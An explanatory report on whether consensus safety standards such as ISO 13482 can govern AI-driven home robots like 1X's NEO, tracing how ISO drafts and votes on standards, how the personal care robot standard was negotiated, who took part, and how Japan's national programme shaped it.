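# Can consensus safety standards govern AI-driven robots in homes?

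## What is a consensus safety standard?

NEO is a humanoid robot that 1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells for use in private homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote that it would reach American households at the end of 2026. According to the maker's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*, NEO is about 1.68 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms, can carry about 25 kilograms, and has a soft polymer body under a washable cover. 1X markets it for everyday household help rather than for any one chore. People still provide much of that help. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised its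 hands, which sense touch and control their grip, but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle ordinary chores.

A home robot moving among children, pets and hot pans can hurt people, and manufacturers rely largely on consensus safety standards to keep such accidents rare. A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of experts drafts and national standards bodies approve by ballot, with no sustained opposition on important points. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The main one for robots in homes is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers "personal care robots", meaning non-medical robots that contribute directly to people's quality of life. A second edition, for service robots in general, is now replacing it.

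### A robot without a task list

In robotics, a policy is the rule that determines a robot's next movement from what it senses now. In a simple robot vacuum cleaner, a programmer writes that rule, for example that the robot should back up and turn if its bumper touches something. A learned policy is a neural network trained to do the same job. In symbols, a = π(o, ℓ), where o is the current camera images, joint angles and touch readings, ℓ is an instruction in ordinary words, and a is the movement command sent to the motors. The robot repeats this calculation many times a second. To train the network, engineers typically collect demonstrations, often by steering a robot through a chore by hand, and adjust the network's numerical parameters until its commands resemble the demonstrator's.

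*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a shift from specialised policies, each built for one skill, to reusable models that many tasks and robot bodies can share. Developers first train a model on broad data to teach it general patterns of movement. They then train it on selected examples to turn those patterns into behaviour that a particular robot can carry out, and use reinforcement learning to improve that behaviour based on the outcomes of the robot's own actions. Some developers continue training after the robot enters service, so that the model retains what it learns in use.

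This design is why the robot has no task list. The instruction is just another input, so an owner can ask for something the company never thought of, and the network will produce some movement, good or bad. An inspector cannot find out how the robot handles a knife by reading its code. Owners may also teach the robot new tasks. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, a San Francisco start-up's $1,688 humanoid that learns tasks and that users can customise.

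A machine that a person steers throughout may not count as a robot in the official vocabulary, which requires some degree of autonomy. IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026), which follows ISO's terms, classes remotely operated manipulators as "robotic devices". The 2014 standard still covers robotic devices used for personal care, because ISO treats them as personal care robots.

Most robots in homes are far simpler than NEO. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than a year earlier, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Domestic robots accounted for 97% of consumer sales in 2024, while robots for care at home came to 536 units, according to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). Suppliers also sold almost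 250,000 professional service robots to businesses and institutions in 2025, and nearly half of those move goods.

Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which are those taller than 140 centimetres. IFR describe these as machines for commercial and professional work, so the figure does not show how many humanoids are in homes. All the totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers. IFR do not scale them up to the whole industry, and advise against comparing reports from different years. IFR also name safety standards among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids.

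### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical technology. Both follow the same rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1*. The 2026 edition is the first to give them a single common set of procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026).

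Each field has a technical committee, and the one for robotics is ISO/TC 299. A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observer (O-member). P-members must vote on the committee's formal questions and contribute to meetings, while O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. Every national body may vote on the two late drafts of a standard, whether or not it belongs to the committee.

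Working groups draft the standards. Working Group 2 of ISO/TC 299, for example, writes the safety standard for service robots. P-members appoint the group's experts individually, and the experts act "in a personal capacity", so they can disagree with the national body that appointed them. ISO/IEC still recommend that they stay in close touch with that body, which votes on the finished draft. Outside organisations such as manufacturers' associations, user groups and scientific societies can join as liaisons. They may comment, and some may send people to the working group, but they cannot vote. People who will live with the robot have no seat of their own. The rules leave it to each national body to take account of "all relevant interests" in its country, so the quality of consumer representation depends on the country.

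### What counts as consensus

ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation, defines consensus as "general agreement". It is characterised by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests", and by a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note to the definition, consensus need not mean unanimity.

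Under ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership, chiefly its chair, decides case by case which interests are "concerned" and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. An objector must maintain the objection in minuted meetings and has a right to be heard. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve the objection, but need not succeed. Sustained opposition is expressly not a veto. The chair can record it and carry on, and the objector can appeal. If the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may settle the matter.

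So a published standard is one that the organised interests were willing to accept. It may not reflect the best available evidence on injuries, and the experts may not have thought it strict enough.

### From proposal to publication

A committee may begin with a preliminary stage, for instance to study a technology that is still too immature to standardize. The formal stages then run as follows.

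| Stage | Document | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Ballot of normally 12 weeks: two-thirds of the P-members voting, plus experts from at least four P-members, or five in a committee with 17 or more |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Comments over 8 to 16 weeks, then consensus among P-members as the chair judges it |
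| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot: two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Approval | Final draft | Six-week ballot with the same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | Final corrections and release within six weeks |

When only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of their votes to pass, because negative votes may not exceed a quarter of the total. Suppose that 27 P-members vote, 18 in favour and 9 against. The draft meets the two-thirds threshold among P-members, but if nobody else votes, a third of all votes are negative and it fails. It passes only if at least nine national bodies from outside the P-membership vote in favour, which brings the negatives down to 9 in 36. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

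A chair can skip the committee stage if the experts agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. National bodies can accept or reject the final draft but not change it, and their comments are held for the next revision. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months lapses, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. A subject still under development can be covered more quickly by a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry ballot and needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in a single eight-week ballot. Even this route is slow compared with a software update, which lets a manufacturer replace a robot's learned policy overnight.

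### How the standards fit together

Machinery safety standards have three levels. The type-A standard, ISO 12100, sets out basic concepts and a general method for every kind of machine. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. For example, ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, ISO 13854 covers the minimum gaps that keep a machine from crushing parts of the body, and ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of the control systems on which safety depends. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine in detail. ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, so it takes precedence where it differs from a type-A or type-B standard.

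This arrangement means a committee does not have to specify an emergency stop from scratch, but it also carries old assumptions into new settings. Type-B standards contain measured values, such as how fast a person reaches towards a machine, that may be based on adults at work. ISO acknowledged in a footnote to the 2014 standard that anyone who uses the figures in some of these documents must consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

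A type-C standard also has a limited scope. ISO 13482 does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. As Mchunu notes, 1X lists NEO's top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres an hour, though this figure has little independent confirmation. If NEO can run that fast, 1X would have to cap its speed to bring it clearly within the standard.

ISO 12100 begins with a risk assessment. The designer identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and judges whether the risk must come down. Where it must, the designer works through three steps in a fixed order. Take an elbow joint that could trap a child's finger:

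1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer shapes the joint so that no gap ever closes on a finger, or fits a motor too weak to injure one.
2. **Protective measures.** If some risk remains, the designer adds a guard, or a sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near.
3. **Information for use.** Only for what is still left does the designer turn to warning labels and the manual.

The order matters because each step depends on more things going right than the one before. A gap that cannot close always protects everyone, but a sensor has to work, and a warning protects only people who can understand and remember it, which rules out small children. The first step is especially attractive for a robot with a learned policy, since a weak motor stays weak whatever the network commands. But it also makes the robot less useful. A robot that can carry 25 kilograms is strong enough to do harm, so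 its designer will also rely on the second step.

The procedure depends on knowing what the machine is for. Under ISO 12100, the designer assesses the machine's intended use, which the manufacturer states in the product information, and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. A competent engineer can write down both for a robot lawnmower in an afternoon, but this is much harder for a robot meant for "everyday household help."

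### Requirements, certificates and laws

In ISO 13482, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" permission and "can" a possibility. A manufacturer that claims to follow the standard has to meet every "shall" that applies to its robot but can skip any "should", so committees argue over single verbs. Even a "shall" can require little. In the footnote on elderly people and children, ISO wrote that "consideration shall be given" to whether the figures fit, so a manufacturer complies by considering the question and documenting it.

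A certificate is a statement, usually from an independent testing company, that a product meets the requirements of a named standard. ISO writes standards but does not certify products. Manufacturers can often check their own robots and declare the result themselves, and both routes count as conformity assessment. A certificate covers only the requirements in the named standard and the version of the robot that the testers examined.

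A standard gains legal effect when a government or a contract uses it. A national body can adopt an ISO text as a national standard, but it remains voluntary. A legislature may then require it by name or let manufacturers use it as evidence that they have met a general legal duty, and a retailer or an insurer may require it as a condition of doing business. Without such a rule or contract, a company can ignore ISO 13482 and still sell its robot, provided the robot satisfies any general product safety law that applies where it is sold.

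## How was the first standard for personal care robots negotiated?

A voluntary standard can benefit manufacturers. Before ISO 13482, makers of service robots faced uncertainty and "a relatively high residual risk", according to Jacobs and Virk (2014), who both worked on the standard. The general machinery standards offered little help with robots meant to touch people, and no international rules yet covered such contact. Virk (2011) explained in *The emergence of personal care and medical robots* that ISO had protected factory workers mainly by keeping them away from the robot while it ran.

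Approval without a standard can also be slow and expensive. In *Developments in Vocabulary Standardization for Robots and Robotic Devices*, Harper, Dogramadzi and Tokhi gave the example of da Vinci, a surgical robot launched in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration was unsure how to assess it and used several methods. An agreed standard might have let the agency use just one. They argued that without standards, new kinds of robot would probably stay in university laboratories.

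### From factory robots to personal care

ISO first had to decide what counted as a robot. Its 2007 vocabulary defined a robot as a programmable manipulator with three or more axes, for use in industrial automation. That left out wheeled bases and some service robots with only two axes of motion. Experts began revising the vocabulary that year, and representatives from Japan and South Korea contributed their national standards. By 2014, ISO's definition required only two programmable axes and no longer mentioned industry.

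In 2009, robotics belonged to SC 2, a subcommittee of ISO's technical committee on automation, TC 184. That August, *Novel activity on international safety standardization for personal care robots* (Yamada and Ota, 2009) described a new working group in SC 2 with an approved project on the "non-medical personal care robot". The group concentrated on how a designer should assess and reduce risk. Gurvinder Virk, a robotics professor, ran the meetings of the group, which was called Working Group 7, as its convenor.

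The group negotiating the standard began with five participants. By August 2010, a meeting in France had drawn 28 people from eight countries, according to *International Standards Efforts Towards Safe Accessibility Technology for Persons with Disabilities* (Bostelman, 2010). Bostelman worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and served in the group as an American expert.

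The members divided up the drafting. NIST's engineers knew industrial vehicles, so the group asked them to write the risk assessment tables for robots that carry people. It later asked them to help Japanese and German experts with a table of robot types and with risk assessment for exoskeletons, robots that a person wears. Members also borrowed from existing standards. Bostelman records a proposal to take text on braking, and test pieces shaped like human legs and bodies, from an American standard for industrial trucks. Members had less to borrow for exoskeletons, and NIST worked with the defence company Lockheed Martin on a list of their hazards, such as a suit moving by itself while someone is wearing it.

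The group missed its deadlines. Bostelman expected the standard in January 2012, and Virk, writing in 2011, also expected it in 2012. The Japan Automobile Research Institute, a member of the group, later gave 2013 as the target in *Personal care robot*. ISO published the standard on 1 February 2014, about two years late.

### How a comment changes the text

The best public account of the drafting process comes from newsletters that Theo Jacobs compiled for euRobotics, the European robotics association. Jacobs worked at Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for applied research, and was one of the standard's technical experts. euRobotics' *Standardisation Efforts on Industrial and Service Robots* (2014) describes drafting as a process of "commenting". When ISO puts a draft to a ballot, each national body can propose changing, deleting or adding text. The working group discusses the comments at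 its next meeting and writes the agreed changes into the draft.

Suppose a national body wants "should" to become "shall" in a clause on stopping distance. Its experts would usually prepare the comment at home in a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the international work. If nobody from that country attends the meeting, the others still have to deal with the comment, but no one can answer questions about it or suggest a compromise on the country's behalf. Many more national bodies can therefore comment in writing than have much influence over the final wording.

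The working groups met about three times a year, rotating between North America, Europe and Asia. ISO 13482 took five years to develop, or roughly fifteen meetings at that rate. The meeting places listed for 2014 to 2016 include Osaka, Jeju, Stuttgart, Hangzhou and Oxford.

In 2014 euRobotics counted eight countries as active in ISO's robotics work. Its 2015 issue added Canada and Denmark, which made ten, and the list was the same in euRobotics' 2016 issue and its 2017 issue:

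- Canada
- China
- Denmark
- France
- Germany
- Japan
- the Netherlands
- South Korea
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

None of them is in Africa, South America or South Asia. In 2016 ISO turned the subcommittee into a full technical committee, ISO/TC 299, and Working Group 7 became Working Group 2. ISO now lists 33 participating and 10 observing members for the committee. Membership has broadened, though a country can belong to the committee without sending anyone to a particular working group.

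### Medical or not

The group originally planned to cover medical robots too. According to Bostelman, ISO 13482 was to have a Part 1 for non-medical robots and a Part 2, due in about 2014, for medical ones. *Towards the Development of International Safety Standards for Human Robot Interaction* (Harper and Virk, 2010) also treated medical care robots as future work. Working Group 7 set up a study group on them in October 2009.

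European law made it awkward to cover medical robots in the same standard as personal care robots. A personal care robot fell under the Machinery Directive and a medical robot under the Medical Device Directive, which had its own family of IEC standards. Those standards also require "essential performance", so the committee would have had to specify both how well a medical robot must do its job and how it avoids hurting people. ISO and IEC moved medical robots to a joint working group, and the 2014 standard excludes "robots as medical devices".

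Whether a robot counts as a machine or a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends. *Robot standardisation* (Virk, 2015) cites the IEC definition, under which electrical equipment can be medical if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, or for "compensation or alleviation of disease, injury or disability". An exoskeleton sold to help healthy people lift boxes is therefore a machine, while a very similar one sold to help someone with weak legs walk is a medical device. This rule is easy to apply because an inspector can read the product information. But *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that the categories overlap in practice, so different rules can govern robots that are basically the same.

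The settlement also left medical robots without standards. The joint group created subgroups for surgical and rehabilitation robots in 2015, but both subgroups' standards were still committee drafts in August 2017.

Ordinary care at home can fall on either side of the line between personal care robots and medical devices. *Robots at your service*, a consumer leaflet from the British standards body BSI, lists help with getting out of bed, bathing and dressing among the things personal care robots can do. Many people who want such help have a disability. If an owner asks a general-purpose robot to lift a disabled partner out of bed, the robot is doing something very close to a medical device's work, but it is still a household machine because its maker never intended that use.

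### Industrial or service

ISO separated industrial robots from service robots by their application, so the same arm can be either. Industrial robots stayed with ISO 10218 and a different working group. This meant the industrial group didn't have to reopen its own standard, but it left gaps. According to euRobotics in 2017, a mobile robot with an arm in a factory counted as industrial, yet ISO 10218 did not directly cover it. Robots for farms and mines fell outside ISO 13482. There were also overlaps, both between industrial and service robots and at the boundary with medical robots. More than three years after ISO 13482 came out, the committee set up a study group under Virk to look for these gaps and overlaps.

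The split also meant that the group writing rules for homes finished its standard without the limits for force and pressure that the industrial group was already collecting. Both groups needed to know how hard a robot can hit a person without injury. The industrial group took its limits from medical literature, forensic science and tests of pain tolerance, and published them by 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for factory robots that work beside people.

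### Three types of robot

"Personal care" could cover almost anything, so NIST suggested an annex to list categories of robot and what each one does. Members proposed many categories, and the committee kept three:

- A **mobile servant robot** travels about and does tasks such as handling objects or exchanging information.
- A **physical assistant robot** adds to a person's own abilities. An exoskeleton is one, and so is a powered walking aid.
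- A **person carrier robot** takes people to a destination.

Focusing on three types of robot let the drafters write specific requirements. A robot that carries a passenger has to stay stable under the load, and an exoskeleton has to fit the body, but neither requirement makes much sense for a robot that brings a glass of water. However, ISO wrote that the standard applies to personal care robots, "in particular" these three types, so another kind of robot can fall within the scope without having any requirements written for it.

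Robots that fit more than one category were a problem from the beginning. Bostelman's own sample entry for the annex was a chair that could carry a person and also lift and place them, which made it both a carrier and a physical assistant. NEO would be a mobile servant while fetching a cup and a physical assistant if it helped its owner stand up. Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Robot Policy*, complain that the standard never defines "personal care" and that its categories leave some robots in doubt. The complaint is fair, though a longer list of types would not have helped much with a robot that changes type between tasks.

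### Why the numbers are missing

On the first page of the 2014 text, ISO warned that "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" existed on pain or injury limits for impacts such as collisions. One reason is that the products were so new. JARI explained that engineers usually identify risks from records of past defects, and very few such records existed for care robots. Data from factory robots could not fill the gap because most of those robots had worked behind fences.

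The range of users was another difficulty. Researchers had studied pain tolerance in adults, but the standard is for people "irrespective of age or capability". Experiments to find a toddler's injury threshold would be unethical. ISO wrote only that future editions might contain more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

The consensus method may also have contributed, because an expert can easily oppose a limit that has no accepted data behind it, and leaving the number out is often the quickest way to agree. This is a guess about motive, since the public accounts do not record that debate. Because the standard leaves out these limits, the manufacturer has to devise a way of estimating the risk for each case and show that any figures it uses are suitable.

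The group turned to supporting documents soon after publication. Some of the standard's concepts were "rather new", as euRobotics put it in 2015, and manufacturers needed help applying them and checking the finished robot. In October 2014 the group planned to publish an application guide as a technical report and the criteria for checking robots as a technical specification. By June 2015 it planned to publish both as technical reports, which can inform but, unlike technical specifications, cannot contain requirements. The newsletters include no explanation for the change.

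ISO/TR 23482-1 and ISO/TR 23482-2 were both committee drafts in August 2016 and still were a year later. ISO published ISO/TR 23482-2, the application guide, first (ISO, 2019). ISO/TR 23482-1, which describes tests such as collisions with crash-test dummies, followed on 27 February 2020, six years after the standard it supports (ISO, 2020). The manufacturer chooses which tests to run, and its risk assessment may justify using others. As Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, ISO acknowledges in ISO/TR 23482-1 that the methods had yet to be widely implemented or evaluated.

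Working Group 2 also considered splitting ISO 13482 into a family of standards, with a part for each type of robot. Each part could be more detailed, and the group could add parts for new types without revising the others. In 2016 the split was a possibility for the coming years, and by 2017 it was "most likely" once the technical reports were out. Instead, ISO reviewed the 2014 edition in 2020 and confirmed it unchanged. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is again a single document.

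### Who was in the room

ISO publishes the names of its working groups and the number of countries on the committee, but it does not list the experts who draft the text, so outsiders cannot count how many came from manufacturers. Some participants have identified themselves, and the newsletters name others. More recently, in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026), Paul Yu, an engineer at the testing company, described joining Working Group 2.

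| Participant | Organisation | Part in the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurvinder Virk | Universities and the CLAWAR Association, a robotics body | Convenor during the drafting, and still in 2016 | euRobotics |
| Osman Tokhi | London South Bank University | Convenor by August 2017 | euRobotics |
| Theo Jacobs | Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute | Technical expert | euRobotics |
| Roger Bostelman | NIST, a US government agency | US expert, worked on risk tables | Bostelman |
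| JARI | Japanese research institute | Proposed a detailed test method | JARI |
| Paul Yu | Intertek, a testing company | Member of the current group | Intertek |

No robot manufacturer appears in the table, though some may have taken part. JARI was working closely with robot makers on a project for a Japanese government agency, and hoped to see Japanese research reflected in the standard. By contrast, the convenor of the industrial group, Roberta Nelson Shea, worked for Rockwell Automation in 2016 and for the robot maker Universal Robots in 2017. Virk wrote in 2011 that the companies directly affected normally write the standards for their sector, but that medical robotics had too few companies to do so. Personal care robots were also a young business, which may be why researchers are so prominent in the table.

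There is little evidence that consumers were involved. BSI wrote in its leaflet that "industry experts and consumer representatives" developed the standard, but did not name the representatives or say whether they sat in the international group or on a British committee. No organisation of older or disabled people appears in any of the accounts. When Virk called for a wider range of people to work on medical robots, he listed researchers, clinicians, regulators and government bodies, but not patients. The euRobotics newsletters invited "general society" to take part, but the users they mentioned were "professional end users".

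Defenders of the system can fairly say that participation was open. In Jacobs's words, the groups welcomed "all motivated contributors". People could attend as observers, or comment through a national committee without travelling, and an EU project offered to refund the travel costs of first-time visitors from Europe. Expertise matters too, because a committee without people who understand braking distances or exoskeleton joints would write a worse standard, however representative it was.

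But open meetings are not much use to people who cannot spare the time and money to keep attending. When the committee met at NIST in early 2018, Working Group 2 met for an afternoon and two full days, according to NIST's schedule. Three meetings of that length take seven or eight working days a year, before counting preparation, flights and the hotel, which cost $125 a night at the group rate. A large company can treat this as part of an engineer's job, but a small charity would have to give up a noticeable share of someone's working year. The refund did not solve the problem, because it was for first-time visitors, and Jacobs wrote in the same notice that only long-term engagement was useful.

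Researchers describe the same pattern elsewhere in standard-setting. *Robots, standards and the law* (Fosch Villaronga and Golia, 2019) argues that private companies usually have both the know-how and the money to keep participating, while consumer associations, NGOs and the governments of developing countries often do not. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly attributes the weak representation of outside groups in AI standardisation to a lack of resources and expertise, and notes that some critics regard broad participation as an illusion.

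The evidence supports the claim that the cost of taking part in negotiating ISO 13482 favoured people whose employers supported them. It does not show that manufacturers dictated the text, since the known drafters mostly came from universities and research institutes. More seats for users would not have produced the missing injury data, but they might have changed the standard's boundaries, because someone who needs help out of bed has little reason to care whether the helper is classed as a machine or a medical device.

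*Regulatory Markets* (2023) also describes a large imbalance between big companies and public-interest groups, but argues that more open procedures would not be enough, because private bodies that do not answer to the public are setting rules on matters well beyond uncontroversial safety engineering. Much of ISO 13482 is ordinary engineering, and experts are the right people to decide how to test a brake, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk to a child a family should accept in exchange for help with the housework. The 2014 drafters tied the acceptable level of risk to the robot's application and intended use, which left the first judgement to the manufacturer.

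## How have national industrial interests shaped the standards?

Experts in an ISO working group act in a personal capacity, but someone has to fund the research they bring to meetings. A government that does so may hope the finished standard will help its companies sell robots abroad. Japan has openly stated this hope, and its agencies have published enough budgets, minutes and progress reports for outsiders to trace how work from a national programme entered an international standard.

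### Japan's project

In 2009 the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a Japanese government funding agency, began a five-year project on practical service robots. It cost 7.405 billion yen, about $80 million at the exchange rate of early 2013, according to NEDO's presentation for the final evaluation (2014). Japanese companies were developing care robots, but they had no international safety standard to follow, no laboratory to test against one and nobody to certify the result. NEDO wanted to provide all three before any other country did, and then to spread Japanese safety criteria and robots to foreign markets.

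Eight organisations developed the test and certification methods. They included AIST, a national research institute; JARI, which also sat in the ISO working group; the Japan Robot Association, which represents the industry; and the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), which certifies products. Panasonic, Toyota, Honda and other companies supplied the robots. Hirohisa Hirukawa of AIST, who led the project, told the evaluation meeting that the companies mostly paid for developing the robots and that public money went into making them safe (minutes, 2014).

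The project built a test centre in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. Engineers there could drive a robot over slopes, crash it into a dummy, test its durability on a moving belt, and check whether radio interference disrupted its electronics. NEDO described it as the only place in the world where a manufacturer could have all the necessary safety tests done.

The project also gave companies a template for scoring risks. In a worked example for a powered wheelchair, the scores follow a simple formula:

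R = S × (F + P + A)

S is the severity of the harm, F how often people are exposed to the hazard, P the probability of a dangerous event, and A the difficulty of avoiding harm once that event happens. If a control fault could drive the wheelchair into a bystander, the assessor enters S = 4, F = 3, P = 2 and A = 3, which gives a score of 32. Tipping over while speeding up or slowing down is easier to avoid, so A falls to 1 and the score to 24. The formula helps a designer decide which problem to tackle first, but it cannot determine what score a family should accept.

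Tatsuo Fujikawa of JARI told the evaluation panel that participants had discussed how much risk was acceptable since the project began and still had no answer. People from the car industry, like Fujikawa, asked mainly whether an accident would kill someone. Some participants from other industries thought it was outrageous for a customer to end up with a bleeding hand. Fujikawa expected society to demand more of robots than of cars, and the acceptable level of risk to vary by use.

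### The first certificates

In the first phase of JQA's certification scheme, assessors examined how a company managed its design work, including the risk assessment, and whether the design met the standard. In the second, they inspected quality control at the factory and tested the product. A company that passed received a licence and remained under surveillance.

A presentation published by the Cabinet Office of Japan gives the dates of the first three certificates:

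| Date | Product | Use | Version of ISO 13482 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2013 | Cyberdyne's HAL for welfare use | Powered leg suit that helps the wearer move | Draft |
| 17 February 2014 | Panasonic's Resyone | Combined bed and wheelchair | 2014 edition |
| 17 February 2014 | Daifuku's area management system | Protects people near fast driverless vehicles in distribution centres | 2014 edition |

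Cyberdyne's head, Yoshiyuki Sankai, told reporters that it was very significant for Japan to obtain the certificate "before others in the world", according to AFP's *Japan robot suit gets global safety certificate* (2013). Panasonic and Daifuku received theirs 16 days after ISO published the standard. They were able to do so because they had spent years in the same project as the people writing the tests. Daifuku's system works in warehouses, so it is an odd fit for a standard on personal care robots. None of the three products has an arm for picking things up.

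By September 2020, 17 types of device had certificates, according to a later presentation from Japan's Cabinet Office. Its summary lists JARI as the project's tester, the Japan Robot Association as the body that proposed international standards, and JQA as the certifier. This arrangement saved time because JQA already understood the standard when it came out. But it also meant that JQA was judging products from companies that were its partners in a government project. There is no sign that JQA was lenient, though a certifier with no stake in the project would have been more convincing to a foreign buyer.

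### From making robots to running them

Japan then turned to the businesses that use robots. In July 2019 it adopted a national standard for running robot services safely, JIS Y 1001, and proposed it to ISO. According to the Japan Robot Association's summary for fiscal 2020, ISO accepted the project and assigned it to a new Working Group 7, and Japan secured the post of convenor. ISO published the result as ISO 31101 on 10 November 2023.

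ISO 31101 applies to businesses that use service robots, typically one like a restaurant with a delivery robot. The owner has to identify what could go wrong, such as a robot with worn brakes hitting a customer, then assess and reduce the risk, train the staff and keep checking how well these measures work. Japan's industry ministry, METI, gave two reasons for welcoming the standard in *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023). It could make service safer at a time of labour shortages, and people worldwide might use more "robot services originating from Japan and high-safety robots developed in Japan".

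The standard is of limited help in a private home because it is written for organisations with managers and employees. A family that buys its own robot has no safety manager and nobody assigned to inspect the brakes.

The Japan Robot Association's summary for fiscal 2024 describes a plan to standardise tests for padded covers that soften a collision and detect contact, so that the robot can stop at once. The association also took part in ISO's wider work on service robots, with the stated aims of keeping out content that would disadvantage Japan and making sure the standards help Japan's industry grow. It thought Japan could win more than half of the international market if it led the standardisation.

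The association's representatives visited Blue Danube Robotics, an Austrian company with an interest in the subject, to ask for a vote in favour of the padded covers proposal and for an expert if it passed. The company's chief technology officer agreed to be the contact and approached the manager of the Austrian committee. The association still needed experts from five countries and planned more lobbying to find them.

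A Japanese trade association was trying to influence Austria's vote, which is supposed to reflect Austrian interests, through a company that stood to benefit. ISO's voting rules practically require this kind of canvassing, and the covers could also prevent injuries, including in homes. The summary does not mention any approach to the people the robots might hit.

### Europe, South Korea and the United States

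Europe's strongest influence on ISO 13482 came through its law. Working Group 7 wrote the standard to be consistent with the EU's Machinery Directive, as Virk explained in 2011. A Japanese company that followed the standard was therefore already working within a European legal framework. The EU also offered to pay some experts' travel costs. Japan and the EU have each spent hundreds of millions of euros developing care robots, according to *Comparing the Development and Commercialization of Care Robots*.

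South Korea got involved early and sought leading positions. It sent six people to an ISO meeting in Washington in June 2007, where 27 people had registered, according to a trip report by 박광호 (Park Kwang-ho), an official at the Korean standards agency. A Korean professor, Moon Seung-bin, became leader of an advisory group on new standards for service robots. In 2024, a Korean professor was elected to head the joint working group on medical robots. The Asia Business Daily headline *We Will Take a Leading Role in Standardization to Ensure Korea Leads the Related Industries* expresses much the same ambition as Japan's.

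The United States contributed engineers from NIST, but its main advantage was private capital. Hirukawa estimated that Japan had invested about 25 billion yen in service robots during the NEDO project. Individual American start-ups were raising 5 or 6 billion yen, and Google had bought several robotics companies. Hirukawa warned the panel against complacency. China has since built a large programme of its own.

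### The autonomy-safety paradox

Countries may also want different things from a standard because they think differently about robots. *The autonomy-safety-paradox of service robotics in Europe and Japan* (Matsuzaki and Lindemann, 2016) compares how institutions in the two regions handle the conflict between a robot's autonomy and its safety. Homes change constantly and are full of inexperienced users, so a useful robot has to monitor itself and learn from what happens. Greater autonomy makes accidents more likely and responsibility harder to assign, but strict safety measures can prevent the robot from acting with the autonomy that makes it useful.

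Matsuzaki and Lindemann concluded that the usual idea of product safety is too narrow. They found that Europe and Japan differed in how they understood a robot's agency (its capacity to act by itself) and in how they thought robots and users should interact.

"Paradox" is perhaps too strong a word, because padding and weak motors reduce injuries without restricting what a robot may decide to do. But the conflict is real whenever a safety measure limits behaviour, such as forbidding the robot to move while a child is in the room.

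Japan dealt with part of the problem by allowing robot trials under special rules. Japanese traffic law had no category for small ride-on robots, so they could not use public roads. In June 2011 Tsukuba began road trials as a special zone, and in July 2015 the government extended the scheme nationwide. But a 2020 Cabinet Office presentation still reported no progress in relaxing the rules for ordinary use.

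Japanese experts also disagreed about what to expect of users. Noboru Sugimoto, an engineering professor on NEDO's evaluation panel, said that there was no such thing as a safe robot, and that tests should reveal a machine's limits and users should then manage the risk themselves. He called this the European way. Hirukawa had just argued that engineers must do more through design, because some users have dementia and not all care staff have specialist skills. Hirukawa's argument is stronger for homes, because visiting toddlers cannot be trained to respect a robot's limits as hospital staff can.

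### Did Japan shape the text?

NEDO reported that project members had submitted the draft of ISO 13482 and led the discussion until publication. The Cabinet Office presentation says the same in almost identical words. According to an award nomination for the project's leaders, also published by the Cabinet Office, half the participants at the ISO meetings were Japanese after the project began. The other delegations, mainly German, British and French, consisted mostly of professors and institute researchers because their countries had no companies making such robots. The nomination dismissively describes them as debating whatever ideas came to mind. The Japanese experts had prototypes and test results, so their proposals were more specific and many passed.

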